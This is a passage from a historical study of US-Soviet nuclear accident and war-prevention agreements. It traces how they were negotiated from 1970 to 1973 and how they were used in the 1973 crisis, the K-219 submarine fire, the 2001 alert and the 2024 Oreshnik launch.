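The commission returned to the accidents agreement in the spring of 1985. At the end of a two-month session, the United States announced that the two governments had signed two "common understandings". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, one related to the 1971 agreement and the other to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. The article did not give the terms of either. An anonymous American arms control official said that the two sides had clarified some of the treaty's terminology and that the understandings "break no new ground".

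The two documents are easy to confuse. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), dated 6 June, belongs to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and does not deal with nuclear accidents. It bars certain missile launches at test ranges while air defense equipment there is operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft forces an exception, the government concerned must report it within 30 days.

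The announcement gave the subject of the understanding on the accidents agreement and little else. The official's remark suggests that the understanding clarified existing duties, though he may have been thinking mainly of the treaty. The safest conclusion is that specialists from both countries were still working on the 1971 agreement 14 years after it was signed, when relations between their governments were poor.

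### Whether an only symbolic agreement would need codes

The 1976 protocol is hard to explain if the agreement was purely for show. Both governments kept it secret, so neither could use it to impress voters. Much of the protocol, such as a code that saves ten minutes of translation, would also be pointless unless somebody expected to use it.

The protocol also became part of American crisis planning. The Defense Department attached the full text to its briefing on how the president could reach Moscow in an emergency, and it described the codes as a way to cut transmission time. This should count in the agreement's favor, because officials explicitly connected a new procedure to the agreement. But it is evidence about the American side only. The Americans did not know what happened to a message after it reached the Moscow terminal, or whether Soviet warning crews had instructions to use the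 codes.

A skeptic could reasonably reply that a permanent commission with a staff and regular sessions tends to produce documents whether or not leaders care about them. The work was also slow. The commission dealt with the arms treaties before the accidents agreement, and five and a half years passed before the codes came into force. The satellite links that the governments had promised on the same day in 1971 were still not officially in service when the Pentagon wrote its paper, although the department considered them highly reliable. And although the protocol was kept from the public, each government could still have used it to show the other that it was cooperative.

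The skeptic's best evidence is that when the negotiators tightened other parts of the agreement in 1976, they left each government free to decide that an event was not worth reporting. They made the messages faster, added the case of the stray missile and required answers to questions. The two governments seem to have wanted a quick way to warn each other without an obligation to do so. That is more than symbolism, and it could have been very useful to a government that wanted to send a warning, but it did little to make a reluctant government send one.

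Officials also used the agreement to reassure the public. In December 1982, Peter Blaker, a British minister, answered concerns in Parliament about the accidental release of nuclear weapons by citing "very effective arrangements between the countries concerned, which are regularly tested," and he listed the 1971 agreement among them (Hansard, 1982). Operators did test the hotline regularly, including monthly checks of the terminal at the Pentagon's alternate command center. Those tests showed that the equipment worked but could not show whether a government would use it to report its own accident.

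## What Moscow and Washington wanted from the agreements

A government's reasons for promising to report its own accidents partly determined whether it would do so. Moscow and Washington each had several reasons for signing the 1971 and 1973 agreements, some of which had little to do with accidents. Most of the evidence comes from American files, so one has to infer Soviet motives from what Soviet officials asked for and what they told Americans.

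### Why the accidents agreement came first

The second round of the arms talks opened in Vienna in April 1970. Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet delegation and Gerard Smith the American one. Semenov raised accidents almost at once. According to a telegram of 30 April, summarized in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), he wanted "organizational and technical measures" against accidental and unauthorized launches, and an agreed course of action if one happened.

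The talks on the weapons themselves went badly. In early July the Soviet government told Kissinger in a note that the two sides were close to agreement on missile defenses and accidents, but could hardly settle limits on offensive weapons in that round. It was willing to conclude the first two agreements without waiting for the third.

Washington would not agree to limit missile defenses alone. On 9 July Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Soviet Union had recently begun building more missile sites, and that limiting only defenses would leave American land-based missiles exposed to a first strike. He was much more relaxed about accidents, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that he did not expect much trouble over the technical means of notification.

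This difference is probably the main reason the accident agreement was signed early. A duty to report accidents did not change either side's arsenal, so neither government lost bargaining leverage by agreeing to it first. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators had resolved the main issues and sent drafts to their governments by the summer of 1971. The treaty on missile defenses was not ready until Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972.

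Both governments also had political reasons to sign whatever was ready. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) describes a White House under pressure to reach some arms settlement as opposition to the Vietnam War grew and congressional support for missile defense and military spending was in doubt. In October 1971, shortly after the signing, the two governments announced the Moscow summit. They had agreed to meet only once lower-level negotiations had made enough progress, and the announcement cited recent advances. The accidents agreement was presumably one of them, but the drafts had been ready since the summer, so the timing is weak evidence that either government signed for the sake of the summit.

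### Whether Moscow wanted a common front against China

Semenov's list in April 1970 also included measures against a war that began with a "provocative attack by a third party". The Soviet Union and China were bitter rivals by then, and China had nuclear weapons. In June Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviets wanted to limit missile defenses to stopping attacks by third countries. Nixon underlined the sentence and wrote "very significant! China" next to it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

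Semenov then handed Smith a note at a concert. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. *“The Real Question…Europe’s Security” VII. Preventing Nuclear War* (Kleiman, 1973) quotes a fuller account from John Newhouse's book *Cold Dawn*. According to Newhouse, the Soviets formally proposed on 10 July that if either government learned a third country was planning a provocative attack, the two would act together to stop it, or retaliate jointly if they were too late. Washington refused immediately and told its NATO allies, two of which, Britain and France, were nuclear powers.

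Moscow could have worried about provocative attacks without plotting against China. A missile launched from the sea may be hard to trace, so a third country could start a war between the superpowers by firing one that each blamed on the other. The only concrete measure Semenov mentioned in April was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which would have restricted the American fleet without affecting China.

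On 9 July, Dobrynin said that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the clause, that he had had doubts about it himself, and that Moscow would not insist on it. But he also called an agreement on provocative attack the major political fact for the Soviet Union. If Newhouse's date is right, the Soviets formally proposed joint retaliation the next day.

Moscow probably wanted an American commitment aimed at China and opened with the boldest version, but was not prepared to give up the rest of the accidents agreement to get it. The 1971 text provides for no joint action against anyone. Its duty to report an unexplained incident could cover a third country's weapon, but would then require only a message.

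The subject came up again in May 1973, when Kissinger visited Brezhnev at Zavidovo, the Soviet leadership's hunting lodge. By Kissinger's account, Brezhnev said that their two countries had a joint duty to keep China from becoming a big nuclear power. Kissinger replied that the United States recognized no such duty. Dobrynin later made sure Kissinger understood that Brezhnev had been serious.

This story comes from *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), a White House record, later released by the CIA, of what Kissinger told Chinese diplomats on 15 May. He was courting China and had a strong reason to play up the Soviet threat. Kleiman reports that Kissinger gave the British prime minister, Edward Heath, a similar warning on 9 May, but Kissinger is the source of that warning too. The Soviet proposal of 1970, which reached the Americans through their own delegation in Vienna, makes the story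 believable.

### From a pledge of non-use to a pledge of restraint

The 1973 prevention agreement began as a different proposal, in which Moscow wanted the two powers to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. The Digital National Security Archive's *Soviet Proposal for Treaty on Nuclear Weapons* (1972) lists a Soviet note and draft treaty in the record of a meeting on 12 May 1972, shortly before the Moscow summit.

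A promise by the two countries never to use nuclear weapons against each other would have strengthened Moscow's military position in Europe and against China. Soviet conventional forces in Europe were much larger than NATO's, and the United States deterred an attack partly by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The promise would have withdrawn that threat. It would also have protected only the two signatories, leaving Moscow free to use nuclear weapons on China. American officials told the Chinese that they could not consider an agreement that implied a right to use nuclear weapons against other countries.

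Kissinger stalled but never quite refused. At the May summit the two governments signed the Basic Principles, a general declaration about their relations. On 7 September the Soviets handed Kissinger another message, which the Office of the Historian's *Post-Moscow Summit Discussions and Issues, June–August 1972* lists under the file name "Nuclear Understanding". Talks continued when Kissinger visited Moscow that month and when Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, saw Nixon in October. Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that from 1971 on he and Dobrynin conducted most important business in a private channel. Few people in Washington were therefore in a position to object or help.

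Kissinger asked the British to help write the American position, which was odd because the agreement might have harmed Britain, an ally. He discussed the Soviet proposal with them from July 1972, and in August he met Thomas Brimelow, a senior British diplomat. Officials in London called the work Operation Hullabaloo. By mid-March 1973 the British had a draft, and Kissinger was going over changes to it by telephone.

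At the May 1973 meeting with the Chinese, Kissinger gave them the last Soviet draft before Zavidovo and the text as it stood afterwards, with American comments on each article. The Soviets had already moved a long way from simple non-use in that draft, and the changes between the two texts show what the Americans were still bargaining for.

| Subject | Last Soviet draft before Zavidovo | Text after Zavidovo |
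|---|---|---|
| Danger of nuclear war | The two governments agree to remove it | Removing it is an objective of their policy |
| Nuclear wars to be excluded | Between the two of them | Also between either of them and a third country |
| Force that may endanger peace | They "will refrain" from it | They "proceed from the premise that they will refrain" from it |
| Quarrels between other states | They consult if there is a risk of any nuclear conflict | They consult only if the nuclear war could involve one of them |
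| Whom they may tell about consultations | Allied governments | Also other governments, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General |
| Commitments left intact | Treaties and agreements | Also "other appropriate instruments" |

The most important change for NATO was calling the removal of the danger an objective, because a government can hold an objective and still use nuclear weapons if the other side attacks. The second change was for China's benefit, since a Soviet nuclear attack on China would now violate the agreement. The change to consultations addressed a fear that the two powers would appoint themselves to supervise other countries' disputes. According to the American comments, this change took account of an earlier "observation", probably a Chinese one.

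The phrase "other appropriate instruments" was also included with China in mind. The United States had no alliance with Beijing, and their main written understanding was a joint statement, the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. Kissinger wanted letters and communiqués to count as commitments that the agreement did not affect.

In their comments to the Chinese, the Americans were less forthcoming about the article on force. They said, correctly, that it now linked any use of force to the danger of nuclear war, but they did not mention that promising to "proceed from the premise" that one will refrain from force is weaker than promising to refrain. The Soviet draft had already extended this article to third countries, so China gained nothing there and arguably lost a little.

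Much of the 1973 text repeated the Basic Principles, in which the two governments had promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and prevent nuclear war. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* dismisses that earlier declaration as "appearance for substance". In 1973 the two governments added a promise to consult and applied the pledges explicitly to other countries.

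The promise to consult is the part of the agreement most likely to help in a crisis, but the Americans did not expect much from it. They told the Chinese that in any situation with a danger of nuclear war, consultations between Washington and Moscow "would no doubt occur in any event". If that was true, the agreement's most concrete duty added almost nothing to what the two governments would have done without it. The Americans may have said this to reassure Beijing, but the hotline exchanges of 1967, six years before the agreement, suggest that they were right.

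### What Nixon and Kissinger hoped to gain

The Americans expected little from the consultations, but Kissinger gave the Chinese three other reasons for the United States to sign. The agreement would gain time. It would also force the Soviet Union, if it attacked anyone, to do so during a period of relaxed relations, so that nobody could blame a long build-up of tension. Finally, it would give the United States a legal basis for acting on behalf of countries with which it had no alliance. According to the written comments, which were blunter on this last point, Washington wanted wording that would let it treat Soviet aggression as a breach of an understanding with the United States, and so justify a response.

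In public, Kissinger said nearly the opposite. He told reporters on 22 June that the agreement would have no significance if governments approached it like "a sharp lawyer" testing the limits of every clause. He also denied that it was designed to protect any particular country. Three days later, according to Kleiman, he said it was hard to imagine an attack on China that would not endanger international peace, which came close to admitting what he had told the Chinese in private.

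He gave each audience the explanation it was most likely to accept, so none of these statements establishes what he really wanted. The changes to the text are better evidence because he had to bargain for them. They show that the American side mainly wanted to keep its freedom to use nuclear weapons in Europe and to avoid appearing to make a deal at others' expense. Both aims were defensive, and not signing would have been the surest way to achieve them.

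The simplest explanation for signing anyway is that Brezhnev wanted the agreement badly and Nixon wanted a good summit. Kissinger told the Chinese in May that the arms talks would yield only general principles that year, and that these would "not be distinguished by excessive precision". The other agreements being prepared for Brezhnev's visit covered subjects such as agricultural research, oceanography and civil aviation, so without the prevention agreement the two leaders would have had little of importance to sign. On a White House recording of 3 May, Nixon seems to tell Kissinger that they had to do this for the sake of something else, like the arms talks, though the words are hard to make out.

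Some European officials told Kleiman that Watergate had made Nixon keener on a harmonious summit and that Brezhnev had exploited this. Moscow proposed the agreement before the burglary of June 1972, so the scandal cannot explain the agreement's origin. It could help explain why Washington stopped stalling in the spring of 1973, although the British had a draft ready before the worst of the scandal broke. On the day of the signing, Nixon met congressional leaders to discuss how Congress might register its support, so he saw some domestic use for the agreement.

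Nixon had little faith in the document as a restraint. "Every war starts by breaking a treaty," he told his press secretary, Ron Ziegler, that same day.

### Why the allies and China objected

Kissinger assured reporters that several NATO allies had been "closely consulted over an extended period of time". This was true of Britain. A West German cabinet minister told Kleiman that only Heath, West German Chancellor Willy Brandt and French President Georges Pompidou knew of the agreement before the signing, that they learned of it in the last stage of the talks, and that they had to keep it secret. Brandt did not even tell his foreign and defense ministers. China, though not an ally, had received every draft.

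The secrecy made a real disagreement worse. West Germany depended on an American promise to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and its ministers wanted to know whether Washington would now have to consult Moscow before defending it. Foreign Minister Walter Scheel flew to Washington on 11 July, reportedly to ask about this among other things, and Defense Minister Georg Leber raised it again a few days later. Leber said on his return that the Americans had assured him the agreement would become invalid the moment the East attacked a NATO member.

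That answer works for an open invasion, but less well for the case that worried Kleiman, a clash on the German border or around Berlin in which the two sides disputed who had started it. Kissinger had named past Berlin crises as examples of what the agreement might have prevented, so he evidently expected Washington and Moscow to consult in a case like that. An inadvertent war might also begin this way, and a quick private exchange between the superpowers could do a lot of good. But it would leave the West Germans waiting to hear what two other governments had decided about their territory. The allies objected to the consultations themselves, which were also the most useful part of the agreement, so treating the allies more courteously during the negotiations would not have removed their objection.

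The French had their own grievance. Between 1958 and 1962, President Charles de Gaulle had repeatedly asked the United States to promise to consult Britain and France if nuclear war threatened anywhere in the world. Washington had refused, yet it now made that promise to Moscow, its main opponent. Kleiman also found that Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, had warned in print in 1961 that separate Western talks with Moscow bred distrust because they raised the possibility of bilateral deals.

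Beijing was in a worse position than any American ally because it had no American guarantee. It too suspected a condominium, or joint superpower rule of world affairs. Kissinger argued that the agreement protected China, since the Soviet Union would have to consult Washington before attacking. But the agreement requires the two governments only to consult and make every effort to avert the risk, not to obtain each other's consent. Kleiman suspected that Moscow could inform Washington shortly before an attack and then claim it was free to proceed.

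The Chinese diplomats who met Kissinger in May asked him to repeat some of his points and offered no opinion on the text. Kissinger told the press in June that he had no particular reason to think China would approve.

### The Soviet campaign after the signing

Moscow celebrated the agreement, while Washington played it down. Brezhnev's spokesman called it "one of the most significant agreements in contemporary international relations", and Soviet commentators later ranked it first among some twenty agreements the two countries had reached since May 1972. Brezhnev said the two powers had a "special responsibility" for world peace. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said the agreement did "not mean a hell of a lot".

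The contrast shows how much the Soviet leaders valued recognition as equals. It is weaker evidence of how much the Americans privately valued the agreement, because Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the Nixon administration tried not to advertise it too much while its European allies were wary.

The Soviets also wanted other countries to endorse the agreement. In his warning to Kissinger, Iklé reported that they had already suggested that Britain join it and had urged the United States to present it with them at the disarmament conference in Geneva. He thought a UN resolution might follow, asking all states, or all nuclear powers, to join or support the agreement or negotiate similar ones. China would then have had to endorse a superpower arrangement it disliked or vote against a resolution on preventing nuclear war.

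Iklé expected a round of such approaches to friendly governments to cause "a certain amount of mischief". He proposed replying firmly that the agreement was bilateral, that it had no provision for other countries to join, and that neither government should seek endorsements without the other's consent. He was willing to let the UN General Assembly take note of the agreement as a valuable achievement.

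Only the approach to Britain and the request about Geneva had happened. The approaches to other governments, the UN resolution and the aim of isolating China were Iklé's guesses about what might come next. They were reasonable, since the Soviets had campaigned at the UN the year before for a resolution against the use of force. But on 10 November 1973 William Hyland, an official on Kissinger's staff, noted that the memorandum needed no further action. Perhaps the campaign had faded, or perhaps everyone had more urgent work because of the war in the Middle East.

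Washington had also sought publicity at the UN. In *Letter Dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*, Malik and Bush (1972), the Soviet and American ambassadors, jointly asked the president of the Security Council to circulate the Basic Principles. A year later, Iklé wanted to prevent Moscow from going to the UN alone with a text that had already upset America's allies.

### What follows from a propaganda motive

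Strong evidence shows that Moscow wanted prestige from the 1973 agreement. It also wanted American acquiescence against China and, judging by its first proposal, a weaker American nuclear guarantee in Europe. A skeptic might conclude from these motives that the agreements were worthless as protection against war, but the strength of that argument depends on what each agreement required governments to do.

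Soviet motives for signing the 1971 accidents agreement are a poor guide to whether Moscow would have honored it. A Soviet leader who signed to impress foreigners, or in the hope of a front against China, would still not want Washington to mistake a stray Soviet test missile for an attack, so he would have his own reason to send a warning. The motive matters more when a message would be embarrassing and the danger seems to have passed, because a government that cared mostly about its image would then probably keep quiet.

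The skeptic has a better case against the 1973 agreement. Its pledges are so hard to check that a government that never meant to restrain itself could sign it, praise it and carry on as before.

Still, boasting about an agreement can make it harder to break. Moscow had told the world that this was among the most important agreements of the age, so it would have looked foolish if it had openly violated it a few months later. Kissinger's plan to use a violation against the Soviets depended on that embarrassment. The plan could work only if other governments recognized a violation, and the loophole that a reporter had pointed out to Kissinger made that difficult. Washington also weakened the plan by telling everyone how little the agreement meant.

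Kissinger, who negotiated the agreement, later wrote in his memoirs that it had achieved little that was positive. His view carries some weight, but he had spent a year taking the dangerous parts out of a Soviet proposal, and an agreement that did little was close to what he wanted. His verdict is good evidence that the United States gained no great advantage. He was less able to judge whether the promise to consult ever made Soviet leaders more careful. That promise was first seriously tested less than four months after the signing, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973.

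## Crises and accidents in which the agreements were used

An agreement may be in force during a crisis without affecting the outcome. To judge whether it helped, one would want to know whether anyone cited it, whether the message went through its channel, whether the message changed what the other side did, and whether the message would have been sent without the agreement. The hardest case to judge is the Middle East war of October 1973, when the superpowers used both the hotline and the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert.

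### October 1973

The two governments had a chance to consult about the Middle East the day after they signed the prevention agreement. Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late on 23 June to warn them that war could break out unless the superpowers encouraged negotiations, according to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but did not want to decide anything that night. Kissinger complained in a private note that the Soviets had raised the subject "without any preparation".

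Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. The Soviet Union and the United States flew weapons to opposite sides, then jointly sponsored a ceasefire that took effect on 22 October but broke down within hours. Israeli forces moved more equipment across the Suez Canal and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a private deal with the Israelis on his way home from Moscow. He was partly right, because Kissinger had spoken to them about moving forces "during the night while I'm flying".

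On 23 October Brezhnev sent Nixon two messages over the hotline, which the leaders had not used since the 1967 war. He demanded that the two powers stop the Israeli violations and hinted that Washington was behind them. Nixon replied over the same line that the Egyptians might be at fault but that he had insisted Israel stop fighting. The hotline worked as intended, but the messages did little to reduce Brezhnev's suspicion.

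Shortly before 10 p.m. on 24 October, Dobrynin telephoned Kissinger and dictated a letter from Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. Brezhnev (1973) wrote in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* that Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally" if Washington refused.

Victor Israelyan, a Soviet insider at the time, later said that Brezhnev had added this sentence himself to put pressure on the Americans. By his account, nobody in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, meant to send troops or expected a military response. The Americans could not know this, and when the Soviet airlift to Egypt paused, they took it as a sign that the planes were about to carry troops. The Americans also thought the front was quiet, while Brezhnev believed that the Israeli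 offensive was continuing, possibly because information was reaching him late.

At 11:41 p.m., less than two hours after Brezhnev's letter arrived, Admiral Moorer ordered American forces to DEFCON III, which Burr describes as the highest peacetime alert for units with nuclear weapons. Kissinger and a few other senior officials had made the decision. Nixon says in his memoirs, quoted in the notes to the published letter, that he called for a firm reaction and even "the shock of a military alert". But Burr finds that Nixon, overwhelmed by Watergate, did not see the letter until the next day and took no part in the discussion.

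### Who invoked the prevention agreement

The same officials wrote the American reply in Nixon's name. It reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. on 25 October, six hours after the alert order, according to a handwritten note listed in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. In the reply, they rejected sending troops jointly but offered to add some American and Soviet observers to the UN's own. They warned that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences" and would violate Article II of the prevention agreement and the Basic Principles of 1972.

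Washington invoked the agreement four months after signing it. Kissinger used it as he had told the Chinese he would, to present a Soviet intervention as a breach of a promise to the United States. But he relied on the article about force, which his own side had weakened in the negotiations, and Brezhnev could have answered that his troops would be enforcing a UN resolution at Egypt's request.

Dobrynin, who had learned of the alert from American radio reports, thought Moscow could use the agreement too. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), he advised his government to invoke Article IV, the promise to consult, and ask Nixon for the reasons for the alert. He wanted the Soviet representative to announce the request in the UN Security Council to "neutralize" what he called the White House's propaganda line.

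Each side could therefore accuse the other, with some basis, of violating a different article of the same agreement. Brezhnev had threatened to send troops, and the Americans had responded to a danger of nuclear war by alerting their nuclear forces before consulting Moscow. The United States could have argued that the letters and phone calls were the consultations.

Moscow did not follow Dobrynin's advice about Article IV. *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (Dobrynin, 1973) reproduces Brezhnev's full reply, which mentioned neither the alert nor the prevention agreement. Brezhnev said he had sent 70 representatives to Egypt to watch the ceasefire and agreed that they would work with American observers. Kissinger was visibly pleased and told Dobrynin he had hoped for such a reaction but had not been completely sure of it.

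Citing Article II probably did not produce this result. Brezhnev ignored the legal argument, and he had several better reasons to settle. American forces were on alert, with an airborne division getting ready and aircraft carriers on the move. The American letter offered him observers as a face-saving alternative. Late on 24 October, Washington had also written to the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, to get him to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops, and on the 25th the Security Council created a UN force instead. If Israelyan is right, Moscow had not planned to intervene anyway.

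The agreement could still have helped indirectly, by making the two leaders more willing to deal with each other. Kissinger told his staff on 23 October that "without the close relationship with the Soviet Union, this thing could have easily escalated". He was speaking in private, so he was not trying to impress the public, but this was the day before the alert, and he was still calling the ceasefire problem a "little flap". Burr likewise concludes that détente, the easing of tensions since the early 1970s, prevented a serious clash. The prevention agreement was one small product of détente, and the October messages do not show its effect separately from the rest.

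### What the hotline added

The better example of a useful message in October 1973 is the one Brezhnev sent Nixon over the hotline on the evening of 26 October, two days after the alert. The Third Army was still cut off, and Brezhnev asked Nixon to make Israel let food, blood and medicine through. He made no threat this time, though he wrote that he would have "the most serious doubts" about American intentions if nothing happened.

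Kissinger sent a copy to the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, to show him how urgent the matter was. At about 11 p.m. he told Dinitz that if Israel did not decide by 8 a.m. to let supplies through, the United States would join the other members of the Security Council in taking up the issue. At 6:20 a.m. Israel accepted an Egyptian proposal for talks and a supply convoy.

This is rare evidence from the receiving side that a message was of some use. It doesn't prove that the message was decisive, because Kissinger had been making tense calls to Dinitz all day and Sadat had appealed to Nixon that morning. The message mainly gave Kissinger something to show the Israelis.

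The hotline was also slow. The message started to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., but the White House did not log it as received until 11:35 p.m., according to the Office of the Historian. Dobrynin had read the far more dangerous letter of 24 October to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone.

Brezhnev's hotline message also complained about the alert, which he said had surprised him and would not intimidate the Soviet Union. Nixon's answer, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, went out at 2:18 a.m. on 27 October, about 50 hours after Moorer's order. Nixon quoted the threat back to Brezhnev and said "these are serious words and were taken seriously here in Washington". He misquoted it, changing "act jointly with us" to "act promptly with us", which made a proposal for cooperation sound more like an ultimatum.

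Kissinger had given Dobrynin an earlier explanation by telephone on 25 October, saying that domestic considerations had been important and that the alert would end the next day. Burr calls the claim about domestic considerations misleading. The later explanation was honest but came two days late. Neither would have helped much if Soviet commanders had concluded on the night of 24 October that an attack was coming.

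But the Americans raised the alert so that Moscow would notice it and worry. If they had been required to announce such alerts, Soviet leaders would have learned of this one sooner, but they still would not have seen it as harmless.

### The fire on K-219

On 3 October 1986, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion in a launch tube of K-219, a Soviet submarine on patrol several hundred miles from Bermuda. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. According to the National Security Archive (2016), three crew members died in the blast and the fire. The submarine surfaced and a Soviet merchant ship began towing it, but the towline broke, and it sank three days after the explosion.

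Gorbachev told Reagan about the fire in a message that arrived two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986). He assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination.

This looks very much like a use of the 1971 accidents agreement, since the negotiators had accidents with nuclear weapons in mind and the first two assurances concern them. It is less clear whether the agreement required the message. Article 2 applies only if a nuclear detonation is possible, and Moscow said it was not. Article 5, which covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, fits better, but it only permits a government to send information.

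The third assurance, about contamination, suggests another explanation. The Chernobyl reactor had exploded in April 1986, and Soviet officials had drawn heavy criticism for releasing late and inaccurate information. "Seems Chernobyl had an effect," Reagan (1986) wrote in *Diary Entry* after he got the news.

The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) is a working record of the Soviet leadership's meeting on 6 October, the day the submarine sank. Gorbachev told his colleagues that their quick reaction had been worthwhile, because Reagan had thanked them and offered help. He added that Raúl Castro of Cuba had praised the speed of the information, since Moscow's friends used to learn about such accidents from the American media. He proposed reporting the sinking, like the fire, to the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and TASS, and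 also informing the other socialist countries.

Nobody at that meeting mentioned the 1971 agreement or Chernobyl. The archive's editors present the record as proof that the leadership had learned its lessons from the Chernobyl disaster, which is probably right but is their inference. The decision to report the fire came earlier, so the record of 6 October shows only how the leaders saw that decision afterwards. They valued the reaction abroad. The agreement did not require them to tell the IAEA, Cuba or the Soviet public, and a government only carrying out its duty to Washington would have had no reason to do so.

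Soviet leaders had another motive not to hide the accident. Reagan and Gorbachev were due to meet in Reykjavik on 11 October, and Western diplomats told The Christian Science Monitor that Moscow wanted to keep relations steady until then. A scandal over a hidden nuclear accident near the American coast could have ruined the meeting.

The Soviet government reported the accident promptly, but the Politburo was less open about some of the details. Gorbachev first suggested saying that experts saw a possibility of contamination at great depth after some time. He then proposed a vaguer sentence, that experts were studying the consequences, and finally said the announcement should rule out any threat of contamination. The navy's commander had just explained that corrosion would slowly release radioactivity, though he expected it to stay near the bottom. The members also worried that the Americans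 might raise the submarine, and Gorbachev wanted the statement to hint at further Soviet measures at the site to discourage them.

The 1971 agreement calls for notice "immediately", but the message probably came about a day late, too late to stop anyone from mistaking the explosion for an attack. The National Security Archive dates the message to 3 October, but Reagan's diary records the call on the 4th. The Harvard Crimson (1986) also reported that the fire broke out on Friday morning and that Reagan learned of it on Saturday.

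Gorbachev's message could still help the two sides handle the accident. The crew of an American patrol plane could see smoke pouring from a hole in the submarine's hull, according to Time's *A Scary Accident at Sea*, but not whether the missiles were safe, so his assurances gave Washington new information. The Americans then told Moscow that their planes would be in the area, and the National Security Archive notes that the Soviets did not treat the American presence as a provocation. That was a modest benefit when American aircraft were watching Soviet sailors fight a fire next to nuclear missiles. There is no sign, though, that anyone in Washington had been alarmed before Gorbachev wrote.

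Moscow did much the same in April 1989, when another nuclear submarine caught fire and sank off Norway. Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Norwegian Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland, and his government notified the IAEA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*. The Washington Post reported that his message reached Brundtland about 18 hours after the fire began and that the delay annoyed Norwegian officials.

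Gorbachev also wrote to Norway, which was not a party to the 1971 agreement. This suggests that a general policy of admitting nuclear accidents after Chernobyl lay behind both messages, whereas the agreement would be a good explanation if he had written only to Washington. The agreement may still have helped, for example because Soviet officers already had instructions for reporting an accident to the Americans, but neither the Politburo record nor Reagan's diary contains any trace of this.

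### The alert of 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level as in October 1973. The direct link between the two militaries, which ran through the Pentagon, was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent Moscow a message through the risk reduction centers. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the message gave the alert level and continued: "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

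Washington handled the two alerts very differently, although they were at the same level. In 1973 the Soviet ambassador heard about the alert on the radio, and the honest explanation took two days. In 2001 the Americans explained the alert themselves, in plain words. The centers were not the only reason for the change. The governments had a working hotline in 1973 and could have sent the same sort of message then, but Washington wanted to frighten Moscow that year, while in 2001 it wanted to reassure it.

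The centers provided a channel that still worked when another had failed, and the staff on duty knew how to handle an urgent message. The 1987 agreement allows such messages but doesn't require them, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe them as rarely used. Without the centers, Washington could have used the hotline or explained the alert when President Putin telephoned to offer help, so the message would probably still have arrived, perhaps somewhat later.

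How much a delay would have mattered depends on what Russian commanders were thinking. People around the world were watching the attacks on television, so an American alert was easy to understand, and relations between the two countries were fairly good. The same message would have been much more useful during a dispute between them, but also harder to believe.

### The Oreshnik strike of November 2024

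On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Moscow had sent Washington an automatic notification 30 minutes before the launch. An American official confirmed that the warning had come "through nuclear risk reduction channels", according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024).

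Russia therefore sent the notice through the 1987 channel, but no agreement required it. The 1988 launch agreement does not cover missiles of this range, and it would have required notice a day ahead. In TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*, Peskov said that Russia had no duty to announce the launch of an intermediate-range missile but that its risk reduction center operates automatically. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he called the notice "simply a responsible move" by Russia.

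These explanations do not fit together well. If the system sends a notice for every ballistic missile launch, nobody made a special decision to act responsibly. If somebody did decide, the notice was a political choice, and Moscow was taking credit for it while threatening the West. Russia had approved a policy lowering its threshold for using nuclear weapons that same week. An automatic notice would be better evidence for supporters of the agreements, because it would mean that decades of routine notices had created a habit that went beyond the written duty. But Peskov had an obvious interest in playing down any suggestion that Moscow had asked Washington's permission, and calling the notice automatic helped him do so.

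The launch could well have been misread. Officials in Kyiv at first said the missile was intercontinental, according to an ABC News report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2024). If a US warning crew had made the same mistake while the missile was in flight, it would at least have known from the notice that Russia had planned a launch.

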